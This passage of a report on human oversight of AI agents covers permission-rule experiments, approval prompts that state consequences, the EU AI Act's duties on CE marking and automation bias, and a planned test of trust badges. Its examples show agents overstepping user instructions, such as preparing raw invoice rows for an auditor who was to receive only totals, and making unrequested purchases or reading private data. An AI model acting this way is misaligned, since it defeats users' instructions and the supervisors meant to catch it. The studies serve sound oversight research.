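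In August 2026, Yan tested an alternative with people who don't work in software. Before the simulated day of emails and travel described earlier, 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The rules weakened protection. People who wrote them blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% for people who approved or refused every action. Rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but once Yan included the time spent setting rules, the time saved was too small to be reliable.

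People set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were prompted about. People who wrote no rules and decided on every action approved only 40% of the excessive ones. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133.

One possible reason is that writing rules made people feel protected, so they read the prompts less carefully. A trust badge could do the same. But Yan didn't test this explanation, and the comparison of prompts isn't entirely fair, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those actions again. The missing prompts can't explain the weaker protection overall, since the 40% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan also recruited some rule-writers later than the other participants, but found a similar result when excluding them.

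Participants felt equally in control with and without rules, so a vendor that tested its permission settings with a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem.

An interface could help by showing people what each rule would do. Every action involving private information in the experiment went beyond the request, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything requested. Only ten of the 35 people chose it, perhaps because they didn't know what the agent would ask for. Yan suggests previewing typical actions before people choose, and turning repeated decisions into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

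### Prompts that describe consequences

Some actions look harmless unless the supervisor knows what came before. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a supervisor who sees only the request can't detect the problem.

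In this November 2026 study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
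| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

According to the last prompt, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The prompt didn't label this as a violation, so people still had to check the agent's actions against the instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment, its effect plausibly ranged from a 20-percentage-point fall in unsafe approvals to a four-point rise. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the stated consequence.

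If unsafe requests were rare, say ten in 1,000, and the same rates held, replacing the short description with the stated consequence would stop about three more unsafe requests. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and take nearly five more hours to decide. A vendor should therefore use such prompts only for actions that could do serious damage. For the developer's deletion, the prompt might state that the folder holds the only backups from before last week's database change.

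A stated consequence can also be wrong, and people may trust it as they would a badge. The software behind these statements detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to its evidence and show where evidence is missing. They haven't yet tested whether people would notice a false statement.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has rules on both a certification mark and the attention supervisors pay to the system carrying it. The mark, called the CE marking, applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants, which usually wouldn't include an ordinary coding agent. When a provider supplies a high-risk system digitally, people must be able to reach the marking easily through the system's interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means, so the marking doesn't have to appear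 beside an approval button.

The CE marking is the provider's declaration that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. For most of the stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, providers assess the system themselves, so a supervisor who takes the marking as proof of an independent test would often be wrong.

Under the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that supervisors can remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this duty is hard to enforce and, because it falls on providers, doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. They question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk itself, and they want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias.

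The training experiment supports their doubts, because most students who had only heard a warning missed the aid's first failure. A provider could satisfy a narrow reading of the duty with a similar warning and leave supervisors little better protected.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set most duties for high-risk AI to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the consolidated law for the date that applies to their product.

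### A test to run before releasing a badge

A vendor can test how its badge affects vigilance by giving all participants the same agent and randomly choosing who sees the badge. The agent's permissions and the number of prompts must also be the same for everyone. Participants should have other work to do, as supervisors normally do.

Suppose each developer reviews 50 actions in each of ten sessions over several weeks, and one action per session contains a planted fault. Before the test, experts rate how much harm each fault would cause. The software blocks the dangerous actions even if the developer approves them. It shouldn't reveal the faults until the end, because feedback would train people in a way that ordinary work doesn't.

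The main outcomes are the detection rate at each severity level and the time spent on each action. The vendor should also count how often people stop correct actions, including unusual ones.

With about 100 developers per group, the vendor would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 40% to 30%, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between a person's results on different faults. With about 115, it could also detect a ten-point change in the badge's effect between the first five sessions and the last five.

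The vendor would need a larger test to show that the badge is nearly harmless, with about 420 developers per group to rule out a fall of more than five points. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore not a good reason to release the badge.

If the badge lowers fault detection, the time it saves may still justify it for minor work. Suppose it saves five seconds per action and causes each developer to miss one more fault over the 500 actions. It then saves each developer about 42 minutes, which is worthwhile only if the missed fault takes less time than that to fix.

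The vendor should run a separate test in which developers choose the agent's mode themselves, because the badge could lead them to turn off the prompts.
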